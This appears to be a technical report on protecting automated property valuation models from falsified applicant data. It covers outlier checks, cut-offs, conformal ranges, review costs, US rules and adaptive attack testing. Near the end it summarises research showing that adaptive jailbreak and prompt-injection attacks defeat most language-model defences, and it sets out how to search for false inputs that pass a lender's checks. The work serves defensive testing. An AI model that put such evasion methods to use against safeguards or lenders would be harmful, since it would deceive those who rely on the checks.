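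He, Stevens and colleagues report that, across six datasets and three types of model, an autoencoder-based attack produced far fewer outliers than attacks that change the features directly. The method depends on having enough data to train a good autoencoder. An owner would also need to limit what the decoder can change, since it might alter the address or the year of construction, which the lender can look up. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on outlier detection to catch crafted inputs.

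Attackers can also leave the row unlike the training data and manipulate the score used to detect it, as when Arce and colleagues removed most of the extra uncertainty on pictures of letters. Bouman and Heskes warn that attackers could also exploit the regions found in their work.

A false input that looks plausible in one application may be detectable across many. Overstating a home's floor area by 12 square metres moves it by 0.6 standard deviations, too little to stand out. But if a broker does this in 100 applications, their average floor area shifts by six standard errors. The lender could detect this by running an out-of-distribution test on all of a broker's applications together.

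Honest brokers can also fail such a test, for example because they specialise in large houses. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that larger batches also make the test more sensitive to small differences between an imperfect density model and real data. On one dataset, the most reliable test wrongly flagged 35% of ordinary batches of 1,000 rows, and another flagged all of them. A broker's honest record from earlier years may be a better comparison than a model of the whole market.

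### Honest but unusual homes

An OOD check flags rare homes whether or not their owners are honest. Those most affected would include owners of converted chapels, very large houses, recently extended homes and homes in places with few sales. The Oslo data contain no sales from the Sentrum district, so for a model trained on them, every home there would be unlike the training data. Many of these flags are useful because the model is extrapolating, but they delay honest owners and may cost them money.

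A nearest-neighbour check can flag many more honest homes where sales are sparse. Suppose the check uses two features, and sales within each district are scattered evenly over the same range of sizes and distances. The lender sets the cut-off to flag 1% of honest homes in the busiest district. In a district with a fraction f of that district's sales, the same cut-off flags a share 0.01^f of honest homes.

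| Sales compared with the busiest district | Honest homes flagged |
|---|---|
| The same | 1% |
| Half | 10% |
| A quarter | 32% |
| A tenth | 63% |

If the lender served only the busiest district and the one with a tenth of its sales, and applications were proportional to sales, the quiet district would supply one in eleven applications but 86% of the false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate would be only about 7%, so a lender that tracked no other figure could miss the difference between the districts.

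The local outlier factor would largely remove this gap because it adjusts for the spacing of nearby sales, but it would protect the quiet district less. With a tenth of the sales, the typical spacing there is about three times as wide, so an owner could move a false row about three times as far before the check flagged it. The lender has to choose between equal false alarm rates and equal protection. Equal false alarm rates seem fairer as long as other checks, such as a register of floor areas, limit how far an owner can falsify the data.

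The lender could also leave the coordinates out of the check, so that a location with few sales doesn't raise the score by itself. The check would then no longer detect when the model is extrapolating to a new area.

Recent tests on other kinds of data suggest that the problem is common. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 14 tables in which rows belong to groups, such as the people or time periods that supplied them. The model had to accept ordinary rows from new groups and reject rows of an unknown class. Thirteen of 14 existing checks rated ordinary rows from new groups as more unfamiliar than those from known groups. The study included no property data, but a district with no past sales is also a new group to a valuation model.

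The usual way of testing, on homes picked at random, hides this because nearly all of those homes come from districts that are also in the training data. On six of the tables, eight checks scored 5 to 16 percentage points better when the ordinary test rows came from known groups rather than new ones.

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy that a vendor could copy. It holds out the sales from one set of districts at a time and scores them against the remaining sales. These scores show what is normal for genuine homes in an unfamiliar district, and the vendor judges new homes against them. The method also gives less weight to distances that shift a lot between known and new groups. In their tests, it scored a row from an unknown class higher than an ordinary row 82% of the time, compared with 74% for a nearest-neighbour check that they had tuned for new groups.

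That comparison is easy to run because it uses genuine home records the vendor already has. If the districts with few sales are also poorer, or home mainly to a minority group, the lender should know this before it applies the check. The check could delay applicants from those districts more often even if it doesn't use wealth or minority status as an input.

Frequent false alarms also give otherwise honest owners a reason to describe a converted chapel as a terraced house to avoid a review, and charging for the review increases the temptation.

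## Setting cut-offs and handling flagged valuations

The number of honest applicants a check delays depends on its cut-off. A lender can set the cut-off without knowing how people lie, but it needs past applications with verified details and has to decide how many honest applicants it is willing to delay.

### A cut-off from honest cases

Suppose a lender has 499 verified applications and wants a check to flag 1% of honest ones. It scores all 499 and puts the cut-off at the fifth-highest score. If a new honest application comes from the same pool, it is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5 in 500, or 1%, chance of scoring above the cut-off.

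That 1% is an average over all the sets of 499 applications the lender might have had. With any one set, the true rate will be between 0.4% and 1.8% nine times out of ten. With 4,999 applications, the range narrows to 0.8–1.2%. If a lender wants a separate cut-off for a quiet district with only 99 verified cases, it has to use the highest score, and the range widens to 0.05–3%.

The verified homes must be separate from the check's training data. A nearest-neighbour check gives any home it already contains a distance of zero, so a cut-off based on those homes would flag far too many new ones. Verification also matters because if some of the highest scores belong to homes with exaggerated details that nobody caught, the cut-off will be too high and similar exaggerations will pass.

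### When several checks run

Five checks that each flag 1% of honest applications will together flag 4.9% if they are independent and 1% if they all flag the same applications. The total can't exceed 5%, however the checks overlap. If each check flags 5%, five independent checks will together flag 23%.

The lender should measure the combined rate on its verified cases. Unusual homes often fail several checks at once. A converted chapel, for example, is unlike past sales and also makes the models disagree. The more the flags overlap, the stricter each check can be for the same combined rate. The checks needn't have equal shares of that rate, and a check on floor area should probably have the largest.

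With five independent checks, requiring two flags before a review would cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1%. But a moderately exaggerated floor area may fail only the comparison with the register, so this rule could let it through.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the same ranking argument to put a range around a price. The lender keeps some past sales, called calibration sales, out of the AVM's training data and records the size of the AVM's error on each. With 99 calibration sales, the range for a new home is the estimate plus or minus the 90th smallest error.

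If the new home comes from the same pool, its error is equally likely to rank in any of 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q. Formally, the homes must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The 90% chance holds even if the AVM is inaccurate, but q will then be large.

House prices break this condition even when everyone is honest, because they change over time. Bellotti (2017), in *Reliable region predictions for automated valuation models*, built price ranges from London sales in 2013 and tested them on 22,145 sales in April 2014. He adjusted the older prices for growth, but the rise over the three months between the two sets of sales was unknown, so he calculated a range for every rise from about zero to 7.6% and combined them. The combined ranges contained 90.6% of sale prices, against a target of 90%. Without this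 allowance, the ranges contained 88.8%, a shortfall too large to be due to chance.

Bellotti's ranges were too wide for practical use. Half of them were wider than 94% of the home's price, because the public data left out floor area, number of rooms and condition. Hjort and colleagues had floor area for their Oslo flats, and their narrowest method gave a typical width of about 32% of the price. For an estimate of £400,000, that is a range of roughly £336,000 to £464,000. This method divides each error by the estimate before ranking it, as Lim and Bellotti (2021) proposed in *Normalized nonconformity measures for automated valuation models*. The Oslo study split its sales at random rather than by date, so it didn't test what happens when the market moves.

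The guarantee holds on average across homes. Hjort and colleagues cite a proof that a guarantee for every possible kind of home would require infinitely wide ranges. A lender can get a guarantee for each district by calibrating each one separately. In Oslo, the best method overall was conformalised quantile regression, which starts with a range between predicted percentiles of the price and moves both ends of the range by an amount learned from the calibration sales. It gave fairly even coverage across the city without separate calibration.

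### Why a chosen input breaks the guarantee

In the invented town, sale prices scatter around the formula by £30,000, so q is about £49,000. The home of 80 square metres, 4 km from the station, gets a range of £276,000 to £374,000. If the owner claims 100 square metres and 1 km, the range becomes £426,000 to £524,000, although the home is still worth £325,000. The ranking argument requires the error to be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and it fails here because the owner chose this row for its large error.

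A lender that monitors coverage, the share of sale prices that fall within the model's range, would hardly notice the false applications. If one application in 118 is false and the range misses the price in every such case, overall coverage falls from 90% to 89.2%. In a test on 1,000 later sales, chance alone typically moves measured coverage by about one percentage point.

Owners can also weaken the guarantee without lying. Bellotti suggests that lenders could use the lower end of the range as a cautious value. Suppose 95% of all homes sell for more than this lower end, and overestimates and underestimates are equally common. If only owners of overestimated homes accept the lender's figure, the share of their homes that sell for less than the lower end is 10%, compared with 5% of all homes.

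### Ranges that allow for false inputs

Bellotti's treatment of price growth suggests a way to make the range robust. The lender doesn't know the true row, but its input checks limit how far the truth can be from the claim. It can calculate a range for every true row that could lie behind the claim and combine them. If no false row that passes the checks can raise the estimate by more than B, the combined range is:

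from (estimate − q − B) to (estimate + q)

The upper end doesn't move, because a mortgage lender has little reason to worry about owners who understate their homes.

In the town, a register of floor areas and a map limited B to £27,000. An owner who exaggerates by the full amount gets an estimate of £352,000 and a range of £276,000–401,000, with the lower end now the same as for the true data. The 90% guarantee holds again as long as lies stay within the limit.

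This protection makes the range 27% wider, and a lender that advances 75% of the lower end would offer every owner, including honest ones, about £20,000 less. Without the map, B would be £144,000 and the lower end would be nearly useless, so a robust range depends on good input checks. The range also doesn't protect against owners who accept only overestimates.

If the width of the range depends on the reported features, the lender must use the widest range that any possible set of true features would get. For example, a lender that can't confirm the building type would have to give a terraced house the wider range of a converted chapel.

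### How many flags are right

Suppose a lender receives 11,800 applications and 100 of them contain falsified features, using the fraud indicator's rate of one in 118 only as an illustration. If the checks catch 60% of the falsified applications and flag 5% of the honest ones, the lender gets 60 correct flags and 585 false ones, so only 9% of the flags are right. The other 40 falsified applications pass.

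The table shows how the result changes with the false alarm rate, assuming the checks catch 60 falsified applications at every rate. In practice, the checks would usually catch fewer with a stricter limit on false alarms.

| Honest applications flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 177 | 34% |
| 5% | 645 | 9% |
| 12% | 1,464 | 4% |

The last row may be realistic where records are poor. In the British data, a check that allowed two records of floor area to differ by up to 20 square metres still flagged 12% of homes whose inputs had not been manipulated.

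If falsified features are only a tenth as common as the fraud indicator suggests, just 1% of the flags will be correct at the 5% false alarm rate. After finding nothing wrong in 99 flagged files, a reviewer may stop looking carefully.

### What a review is worth

Clear Capital (2026), which sells an automated alternative, says that a full appraisal can cost hundreds of dollars and take up to five days. In *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, McNamara (2026) reports that US lenders are preparing for higher fees and delays as a new appraisal report format, compulsory from 2 November 2026, shrinks an ageing pool of appraisers.

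Suppose an appraisal costs £400. Ordering one for all 645 flags costs £258,000, or £4,300 for each falsified application caught. The lender should compare this with the loss it avoids:

- A company that buys a home at an estimate inflated by £36,000 loses the full £36,000, so the review easily pays for itself.
- A lender that advances 75% of the false £475,000 estimate lends £31,250 more than the home is worth. It loses that money only if the borrower defaults. If it would otherwise lose nothing, the review pays when more than about one in seven of these borrowers would default.
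- A lender that advances 75% of an estimate inflated by £36,000 lends about £271,000 on a home worth £325,000. It would probably recover its money even after a default, unless prices fell sharply or the sale was expensive.

Even if the average cost per catch is £4,300, additional catches can cost much more. Suppose a stricter cut-off would flag 10% of honest applications instead of 5% and catch 70 falsified ones instead of 60. The extra 595 appraisals would cost £238,000, or £23,800 for each additional catch. The lender should tighten the cut-off only while each additional catch saves more than it costs.

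### The reject option

Statisticians call a model's ability to withhold an answer the reject option. In its classic form, the model gives an estimate only if the expected loss from giving it is no more than a fixed penalty for rejecting. When the loss is squared error, the expected loss is the predictive variance, which includes noise and model uncertainty.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a rule that ignores noise in the data. They define regret as the extra loss from predicting with a model trained on limited data instead of with the true relationship. The model rejects an input when its expected regret exceeds a fixed penalty for rejecting. They prove that this rule gives the lowest average penalty when accepted predictions are scored by regret. For squared error, expected regret equals the variance due to model uncertainty.

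The claim of 379 square metres in the invented town barely increased total uncertainty but raised model uncertainty about tenfold, so it could easily pass a limit on the first but would fail a limit on the second. An appraiser who visits an unusual home can reduce model uncertainty, but can't predict how the buyer and seller will haggle. Model uncertainty is therefore the better guide to which homes to send for appraisal, while total uncertainty matters more for how much to lend.

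Both rules accept the more moderate claim of 112 square metres because both assume the reported features are true. To account for lying, the lender has to add the probability that the row is false, multiplied by the resulting loss. Franc and Paplham illustrate their rule with a single feature and ten training examples, so its usefulness for valuing property is untested.

### What to do with a flag

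If the loan would be safe even without the suspect input, the lender can approve it without asking the owner anything. Otherwise, the next step depends on what caused the flag.

| Flag | Possible honest reason | First step | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area above the register | An extension, or different measuring rules | Ask for a phone scan or building plans | Use the lower area, or order an appraisal |
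| Photographs look edited | A replaced sky | Request new photographs through the lender's app | Send someone to visit |
| Models disagree | A renovation since the last sale | Verify the inputs that only the higher models use | Order an appraisal |
| Home unlike past sales | A rare home | Confirm the building type and address | Appoint a valuer who knows such homes |

Cheap first steps save a lot of money. Suppose they cost £20 per flag and clear 80% of the honest applicants but none of the falsified applications. The lender then orders 177 appraisals instead of 645, and the total cost falls from £258,000 to £83,700, or about £1,400 for each falsified application caught.

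The lender can offer the lower value and invite the owner to provide evidence for the higher one. An honest owner in a hurry may accept the lower value, and one with a genuine extension can prove it exists. A tax office should instead start from the higher value, since its applicants gain by understating what their property is worth.

Sometimes it is better not to give an automated value. A converted chapel, for example, may be good security for a loan even though the AVM has too few similar sales to price it. The lender should make clear to the owner that the lack of an automated value is not a refusal of the loan.

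Human reviewers make mistakes too, and Eriksen and colleagues' study of appraisers suggests that some favour figures that help a sale go through. A reviewer who measures the home before seeing the owner's figure has less opportunity to be influenced by it. The lender should also record what each review found, including which flags were wrong, so that it can see which checks are worth running.

### Why the lender also needs random samples

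A lender that reviews only flagged applications will not see the 40 falsified ones that passed, and could conclude from its 60 catches that it had caught them all.

A random sample includes applications whether or not a check flagged them. If one application in 118 is falsified, a sample of 300 contains at least one with a probability of:

1 − (117/118)³⁰⁰ = 92%

This is the chance of finding a falsified application only if the reviewers recognise every one they see. If they recognise half, it falls to 72%. They therefore need independent evidence, such as a new measurement, because rereading the owner's form would reveal little.

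If the lender samples only applications that passed, falsified ones are rarer, at 40 in 11,155. A sample of 300 has a 66% chance of containing at least one, and the lender needs about 710 to get back to 92%. Finding none is weak evidence that there are none. Even if 1% of all applications were falsified, a random sample of 300 would miss them all about 5% of the time.

Measuring how many falsified applications the checks miss takes a larger sample. If the lender verified 1,000 applications that passed, it would usually find between one and seven falsified ones, which scales up to an estimated 11 to 78 among all the applications that passed. Since the flags caught 60, the estimated catch rate could be anywhere from 43% to 84%. Several years of samples would narrow this range if the checks and the applicants' behaviour stayed much the same.

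A computer should choose the sample so that brokers and loan officers can't influence it. The reviewer shouldn't know which files a check has flagged. The legitimate files in the sample also give the lender new verified cases for resetting its cut-offs. Flagged files that were later cleared can't replace them, because they all scored above the old cut-off.

### The US rule and other standards

Many US lenders must do random testing by law. Six federal agencies published the rule in the Federal Register as *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), and it took effect on 1 October 2025. It requires lenders to adopt policies, practices, procedures and control systems that meet five standards. The table's second column suggests measures a lender could choose, but the rule doesn't prescribe them.

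| Standard | A measure that could help to meet it |
|---|---|
| Ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates | Test errors and stated ranges on recent sales |
| Protect against the manipulation of data | Verify inputs and record who changed them |
| Seek to avoid conflicts of interest | Stop brokers from choosing among valuations |
| Require random sample testing and reviews | Verify files chosen by chance, flagged or not |
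| Comply with nondiscrimination laws | Compare errors and false alarms between groups |

The first four come from the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, and the agencies added the fifth. In explaining the rule, the agencies wrote that discriminatory data or assumptions may result in a form of data manipulation, so "manipulation" could cover more than a borrower misstating floor area.

The rule applies when a mortgage lender, or an issuer of securities backed by mortgages, uses an AVM to value a borrower's main home for certain decisions, including making or changing a loan, cutting a home-equity credit line and waiving an appraisal. It doesn't apply to monitoring existing loans, to companies that use an AVM only to make offers for homes, or to tax offices that value a district. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025), the rule also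 covers business loans secured on the borrower's main home.

Some commenters on the draft wanted the rule to apply to AVM vendors, because lenders have no control over how vendors build their models. The agencies kept the duty on lenders and issuers, as the law does, and expect them to get the necessary help from their vendors. Lenders are exempt when Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac uses its own AVM to decide whether to waive an appraisal, because that company then has to meet the standards for the model.

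The rule leaves the details to each lender and sets no maximum error, false alarm rate or sample size. Some commenters asked for specific controls, but the agencies wanted lenders to be able to adapt their controls to their size and to new technology. Mayer Brown notes that the agencies also declined to issue extra guidance, and that lenders that break the rule face only the penalties in existing law. A lender could therefore have a written policy for every standard and still use weak checks.

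The agencies behind the rule had pointed lenders to 2011 guidance on testing models. Three of the six agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new version is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC, one of the three, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The revision left the five standards in place, but it gives lenders even more freedom in how they test their models.

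Professional bodies are more specific about accuracy. For the first standard, a lender could use the European AVM Alliance's advice on asking prices, IAAO's 90% target for descriptive data and the 10% margin in MISMO's proposed confidence score. The lender still has to choose its own cut-offs and sample sizes for protection against manipulation.

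## Testing the defences against an attacker who knows them

Even a lender with a written policy for every standard in the US rule needs to attack its own system to find out how large a lie its checks let through. A tester takes homes whose true details are known, poses as a dishonest applicant, and looks for the false details that raise the estimate most without triggering a review. This is an adaptive attack, because the tester designs it around the checks.

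### The procedure

1. Choose a few hundred homes with verified details, including some unusual ones.
2. Mark the inputs that an applicant could falsify and set a limit for each. All other inputs keep their true values.
3. Write down every check exactly as it runs on real applications, with its cut-off. The minimum confidence score for automatic acceptance counts as a check.
4. For each home, search for the row that gives the highest estimate and passes every check. A tax office would look for the lowest estimate.
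5. Repeat the search with less knowledge of the system.
6. Report the valuation error that remains.

In symbols, let x be the true row, v the home's true value and f the model. Each check j gives a row a score sⱼ and flags it above the cut-off tⱼ. The tester looks for:

remaining error = the largest f(x′) − v over all allowed rows x′ with sⱼ(x′) ≤ tⱼ for every j

The only evidence of the true value v is usually a sale price, which is affected by haggling and luck. The tester should therefore also report f(x′) − f(x), the part of the error that the crafted input adds.

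The home of 80 square metres, 4 km from the station in the invented town, is worth £325,000. The lender runs four checks. A register check accepts a claimed floor area up to 10% above the recorded one, and a map fixes the distance to within 100 metres. An agreement rule flags any estimate more than 10% above the indexed sale price of £330,000. An out-of-distribution (OOD) check flags rows with a squared Mahalanobis distance above 9.21. The table shows what the search finds with all four checks on, and then with some switched off.

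| Checks running | Highest estimate that passes | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| All four | £352,000 | £27,000 |
| All except the register | £363,000 | £38,000 |
| All except the map | £363,000 | £38,000 |
| All except the agreement rule | £352,000 | £27,000 |
| All except the OOD check | £352,000 | £27,000 |
| OOD check only | £547,000 | £222,000 |

For this home, the agreement rule and the out-of-distribution check add nothing while the other two defences work. But if the register wrongly listed the home at 88 square metres, the owner could claim 96.8 and get a valuation of about £378,000, which the agreement rule would limit to £363,000. The tester should therefore include some homes with realistic mistakes in the lender's own evidence.

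A report is more useful if it gives the median remaining error, the error exceeded by the worst 5% of homes, and the largest error found, rather than an average over all the homes, which would hide the worst cases. A lender that advances 75% of the estimate can also count the homes that the search makes the model overvalue by more than a third, since the loans on them would exceed what the homes are worth.

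### Why attacks that ignore the checks flatter them

Suppose the tester instead generates false rows by looking only at the model. The most efficient way to add £150,000 to the home's estimate is to claim 112 square metres at 2.2 km. The register, the map and the agreement rule all flag this row. If the tester repeats this for 100 homes, they could report that the checks caught 100% of attacks. But an owner who knows about the 10% tolerance claims 88 square metres and passes every time.

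The share of attacks caught depends on which attacks the tester chose, and it can reach 100% even if the defences don't limit an attacker who uses different ones. Measuring the valuation error an attacker can still cause despite the defences avoids this problem, provided the tester searches thoroughly for attacks.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting images altered to mislead a classifier. These methods generally relied on some property that separated the altered images produced by existing attacks from normal ones. Carlini and Wagner searched for small changes that would mislead the classifier and the detector together, and they defeated all ten methods. The properties came from the particular attacks, and an altered image could mislead the classifier without having them.

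Many later designers did try to attack their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though most had already undergone some adaptive test. Designers may stop searching for weaknesses too soon, so a lender should give the testing to someone who benefits from finding a large error.

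The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or obey hidden instructions. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero.

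These results are strong evidence about how to test defences, but weaker evidence about how well checks on property data will perform, because someone attacking an image classifier can usually change every pixel, while a mortgage applicant can't change the land register.

### Full, partial and query-only knowledge

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data. It sorts attackers by what they know, and the same division works for an AVM.

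| Knowledge | What the tester may use | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The model, the checks and every cut-off | A dishonest employee, or anyone with a leaked copy |
| Partial | Public sales, published estimates and a general idea of the checks | A broker or an organised fraudster |
| Query-only | The results of a limited number of applications | An ordinary applicant |

A tester with partial knowledge trains a substitute model on public sales, finds a false row that misleads it, and submits that row to the real system. How well this works depends on transfer, which is how often rows that mislead the substitute also mislead the real system. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 15 of the 53 studies had measured transfer.

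The tester should allow the attacker only as many queries as a real applicant could make, whether the attacker is probing the model or the cut-offs. Suppose an owner suspects that the most extra floor area the lender will accept is between 80 and 100 square metres. Each application reveals whether one claim passes, so by halving the range each time, the owner can find the limit to within a square metre in five applications. The tester can run this search with and without the lender's record of earlier claims for the same address to see how much protection the record adds.

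The full-knowledge result gives the lender an error limit that doesn't depend on secrecy. The other two results show how much of that error the most likely attackers could cause. If an attacker can cause an error of £27,000 with full knowledge but only £5,000 with five queries, much of the lender's protection depends on secrecy, and a former employee could remove that protection.

### Checking that the search works

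A small remaining error can mean that the checks are good or that the attacker's search is bad. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) found a clear example of a bad search in *TabAttackBench*, where they ran five attacks with full knowledge of the target model on four models and eleven datasets. The basic iterative method (BIM), one of the five, takes repeated steps in the direction that most increases the model's error and stays within a set distance of the true row. Against one type of neural network, BIM did worse when it was allowed to change the row more, and on one dataset its success rate fell from 100% to about 40%.

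The best possible attack cannot succeed less often when larger changes are allowed, because every row within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. The measured success rate fell at larger limits because the attack was overshooting. When He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the success rate stayed high at every limit. A tester who had used only the original settings could have wrongly concluded that the network resisted large changes.

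This suggests some simple tests of the search itself:

- Loosening a limit or switching off a check should never reduce the largest error found.
- Full knowledge should find at least as large an error as partial or query-only knowledge.
- A search from several starting rows should give similar answers. If one start does much better than the rest, there may be better ones still.
- A few thousand random rows shouldn't beat the search.

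An AVM often has so few changeable inputs that the tester can try every combination instead of searching for an attack. Suppose an applicant can misstate the floor area by up to 8 square metres either way (17 whole numbers), choose among three bedroom counts and two conditions, claim any of 20 years for the last remodel, and say whether there is a balcony. That makes 17 × 3 × 2 × 20 × 2 = 4,080 rows per home, or about 4 million for 1,000 homes. A tree model can value that many rows quickly, and the result is exact for those inputs. Photographs and free text have too many possible versions for this, so testing them still requires a search.

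### What the research on tables covers

Little published work tests attacks on regression models, which predict a number, as a lender's valuation model does. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 61 attacks in the 53 studies they reviewed, and only three were designed for regression. The other 58 were designed for classification, where the model picks a category.

Adapting a classification attack to prices mostly means changing its target. Measuring its success is harder. One of the regression studies in the review measured how far the attack moved the prediction from its original value. If an AVM undervalues a home by 8% and a lie adds about 8%, the attack counts as a success by that measure, even though the final estimate is accurate. Another study reported both the movement and the distance from the true outcome, which is what a lender needs. The review singles out one study of credit scoring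 for measuring success by the money the bank lost.

Only 19 of the 53 studies tested their attack against any defence, and only four tried more than one. Eighteen used adversarial training, and the review describes just one detector, built for network security. It uses separate models for features the attacker can change directly, features that change as a result, and features the attacker can't change. A vendor could copy this design by comparing an estimate based on location and past sales with one that also uses the owner's claims.

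Another defence in the review shows why adaptive tests matter. It adds new yes-or-no features, each calculated from existing ones by a fixed rule. Real records always satisfy these rules, and an attacker who doesn't know them will usually break some. But an attacker who knows the rules can recalculate the extra features after every change, so the defence may offer little protection.

The constrained adaptive attack, published in 2023, is a useful starting point for testing a neural network. It begins with a fast search that follows the model's gradients and repairs any row that breaks a known relationship between features. Rows for which this fails go to a slower genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful rows from each round and alters and combines them for the next. "Adaptive" seems to refer to how the fast search adjusts its step size, not to the attack accounting for a defence.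 The tester has to add the lender's checks to the list of constraints. With boosted trees, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, only the genetic part is useful.

#### An outlier check against five attacks

*TabAttackBench* gives some idea of how much a detector's apparent quality depends on the choice of attack. It reports, for four models, how many crafted rows a rule based on Mahalanobis distance would mark as outliers. Three of the attacks, including BIM, limit the largest change to any one feature and tend to use that allowance on nearly all the numerical features. The other two, Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, search for the smallest total change that alters the model's output.

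| Dataset | Three attacks that limit the largest change | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| house_16H | nearly 100% | 36–65% | 38–74% |
| Compas | 100% | 6–9% | 22–51% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 2–9% | 12–39% |

The dataset closest to property valuation is house_16H, where the task is to classify house prices in areas of the United States as high or low from 16 census figures. A designer who tested the outlier rule only on the first three attacks would report near-perfect detection, but either of the other two would get many rows past it.

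Some of the detection rates are low because the attack hardly changed the rows, so they still looked normal. This happened on the Compas data, where Carlini and Wagner's attack often failed. The low rate on the Electricity data is more worrying, because the attack misled three of the four models nearly every time and the rule flagged fewer than one row in ten. None of the five attacks was designed to avoid the rule.

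The printed formula gives the distance between the crafted row and the original, which a lender never sees, but the accompanying text describes distance from the data as a whole. If the calculation followed the formula, the percentages show how far the attacks moved each row and are only indirect evidence of how a working detector would perform.

### Do the crafted records still make sense?

An attack that produces impossible homes makes the checks seem more effective than they are, because simple rules catch it. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 tried in some way to keep the crafted rows possible. Thirty-eight kept values within valid types or ranges, 33 left alone the features that an attacker couldn't change, and 28 preserved links between features, but only 13 did all three.

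A row can be possible and still look odd to an expert. Eleven studies considered whether a crafted row would look plausible, but they didn't agree on how to measure this. Many of the studies limited the total distance a row could move, which doesn't show whether the row is plausible.

Categorical inputs such as property type are a particular problem, because most of the attacks in *TabAttackBench* hardly changed them when the target was a neural network. A lender that used those attacks would rarely test what happens when an owner describes a converted chapel as a terraced house.

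The exception, projected gradient descent (PGD), changed about half of the columns that represent categories, which is also a bad sign. The Adult dataset has eight categorical features, spread over 99 yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value. Switching a person from one occupation to another changes two columns, so switching all eight features would change only 16. A row in which half of the columns have changed must describe someone with several occupations at once, or with fractions of them, which no application form would accept.

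A model trained on real data can also generate impossible rows. The review cites a finding that up to 99% of the rows from some generators broke known rules about the data. The remedy is to repair or discard such rows before counting successes.

According to the review, Kireev and colleagues see no need for a false row to resemble the original. That is right for an automated lender with no outlier check and no human reviewer. If the lender has either, an odd-looking row can be caught. The procedure above accounts for this by including those checks in the search, so the tester doesn't need a separate definition of plausibility.

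### False features in Munich's rent data

The published test closest to a false entry on a valuation form is about rents. A German rental guide gives the typical rent for a flat with given features, and courts use it in disputes over rent increases, so both landlords and tenants have an interest in its figures. Trinkaus and Kauermann (2023), in *Can machine learning algorithms deliver superior models for rental guides?*, trained eight types of model on 3,024 Munich flats with an average rent of €11.72 per square metre. They then falsified one feature at a time and recorded the error for the most damaging feature.

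The table shows five of the models. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the typical shift in predicted rent, assuming the shift is unrelated to the model's ordinary errors. All figures are in euros per square metre.

| Model | Typical error, true features | Typical error, one false feature | Implied shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.40 | 3.63 | 2.7 |
| Linear regression | 2.44 | 3.22 | 2.1 |
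| Neural network | 2.45 | 3.16 | 2.0 |
| Random forest | 2.50 | 3.10 | 1.8 |
| Bagged trees | 2.61 | 4.17 | 3.3 |

XGBoost was the most accurate model on true data but one of the least accurate on false data. A vendor that chose it over linear regression would reduce its error by €0.04 if all the data were true, but increase it by €0.41 under this attack. One false feature typically changed the linear model's rent estimate by about 18% of the average rent.

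Random forests and bagged trees both average many decision trees, yet they ranked at opposite ends of the table. Leaf size may explain the difference. In the published settings, each leaf of the random forest had to contain at least 25 flats, while a leaf of the bagged trees could apparently contain just one. Large leaves probably smooth out quirks that an attacker can exploit with a false feature. A vendor could easily test this by changing the minimum leaf size and running the attack again.

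Trinkaus and Kauermann conclude that rental guides should keep using classic regression. Their figures support choosing it over XGBoost, but the random forest and the neural network both had slightly smaller errors than linear regression under attack. Their stronger argument for regression is probably that courts need to see how each feature affects the rent.

The study also understates the worst case, because its formula finds the single lie that causes the largest average error across all flats. A real landlord would choose the lie that works best for their own flat. Suppose that lying about the kitchen adds £40,000 to one flat's valuation and nothing to another's, and lying about the balcony does the reverse. Each lie adds £20,000 on average, so the study's method would give a worst case of £20,000. If each landlord chose the better lie, both flats would be overvalued by £40,000.

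The procedure for lenders therefore runs a separate search for each home. It also includes the checks, which the Munich study didn't test. A rule or a record might have caught some of the most damaging falsifications, such as a false claim that a flat has an open kitchen.

### What an image-based valuation model looks at

Wan and Lindenthal (2022), in *Towards Accountability in Machine Learning Applications*, tested whether an AVM that uses street-level photographs of houses in Cambridge, England, based its estimates on sensible parts of the picture. They did not attack the model, but an attacker could use their findings to decide what to change in a picture.

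The AVM has two stages. A hedonic regression predicts the price from features such as floor area and distance to the centre. An image classifier then looks at the photograph and predicts which fifth of the regression's errors the house belongs to, from the most overvalued to the most undervalued. The test works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches.
2. Hide random patches, run the classifier again, and repeat many times. A simple linear model then estimates which patches did most to produce the original answer.
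3. Use separate software to find the doors, windows, trees and cars.
4. Calculate what share of the important area belongs to each type of object.
5. Divide this by the object's share of the whole picture. A result above 1 means that the classifier relies on the object more than its size would explain.

If cars fill 5% of a picture but 15% of the important area, for example, their ratio is 3.

Wan and Lindenthal ran the same test on a classifier that estimates when a house was built. The classifier relied mainly on windows and doors, as architects do. The AVM relied more on indirect signs of value, such as cars. Wan and Lindenthal had hoped for this, because estate agents had told them that expensive cars indicate a wealthy neighbourhood.

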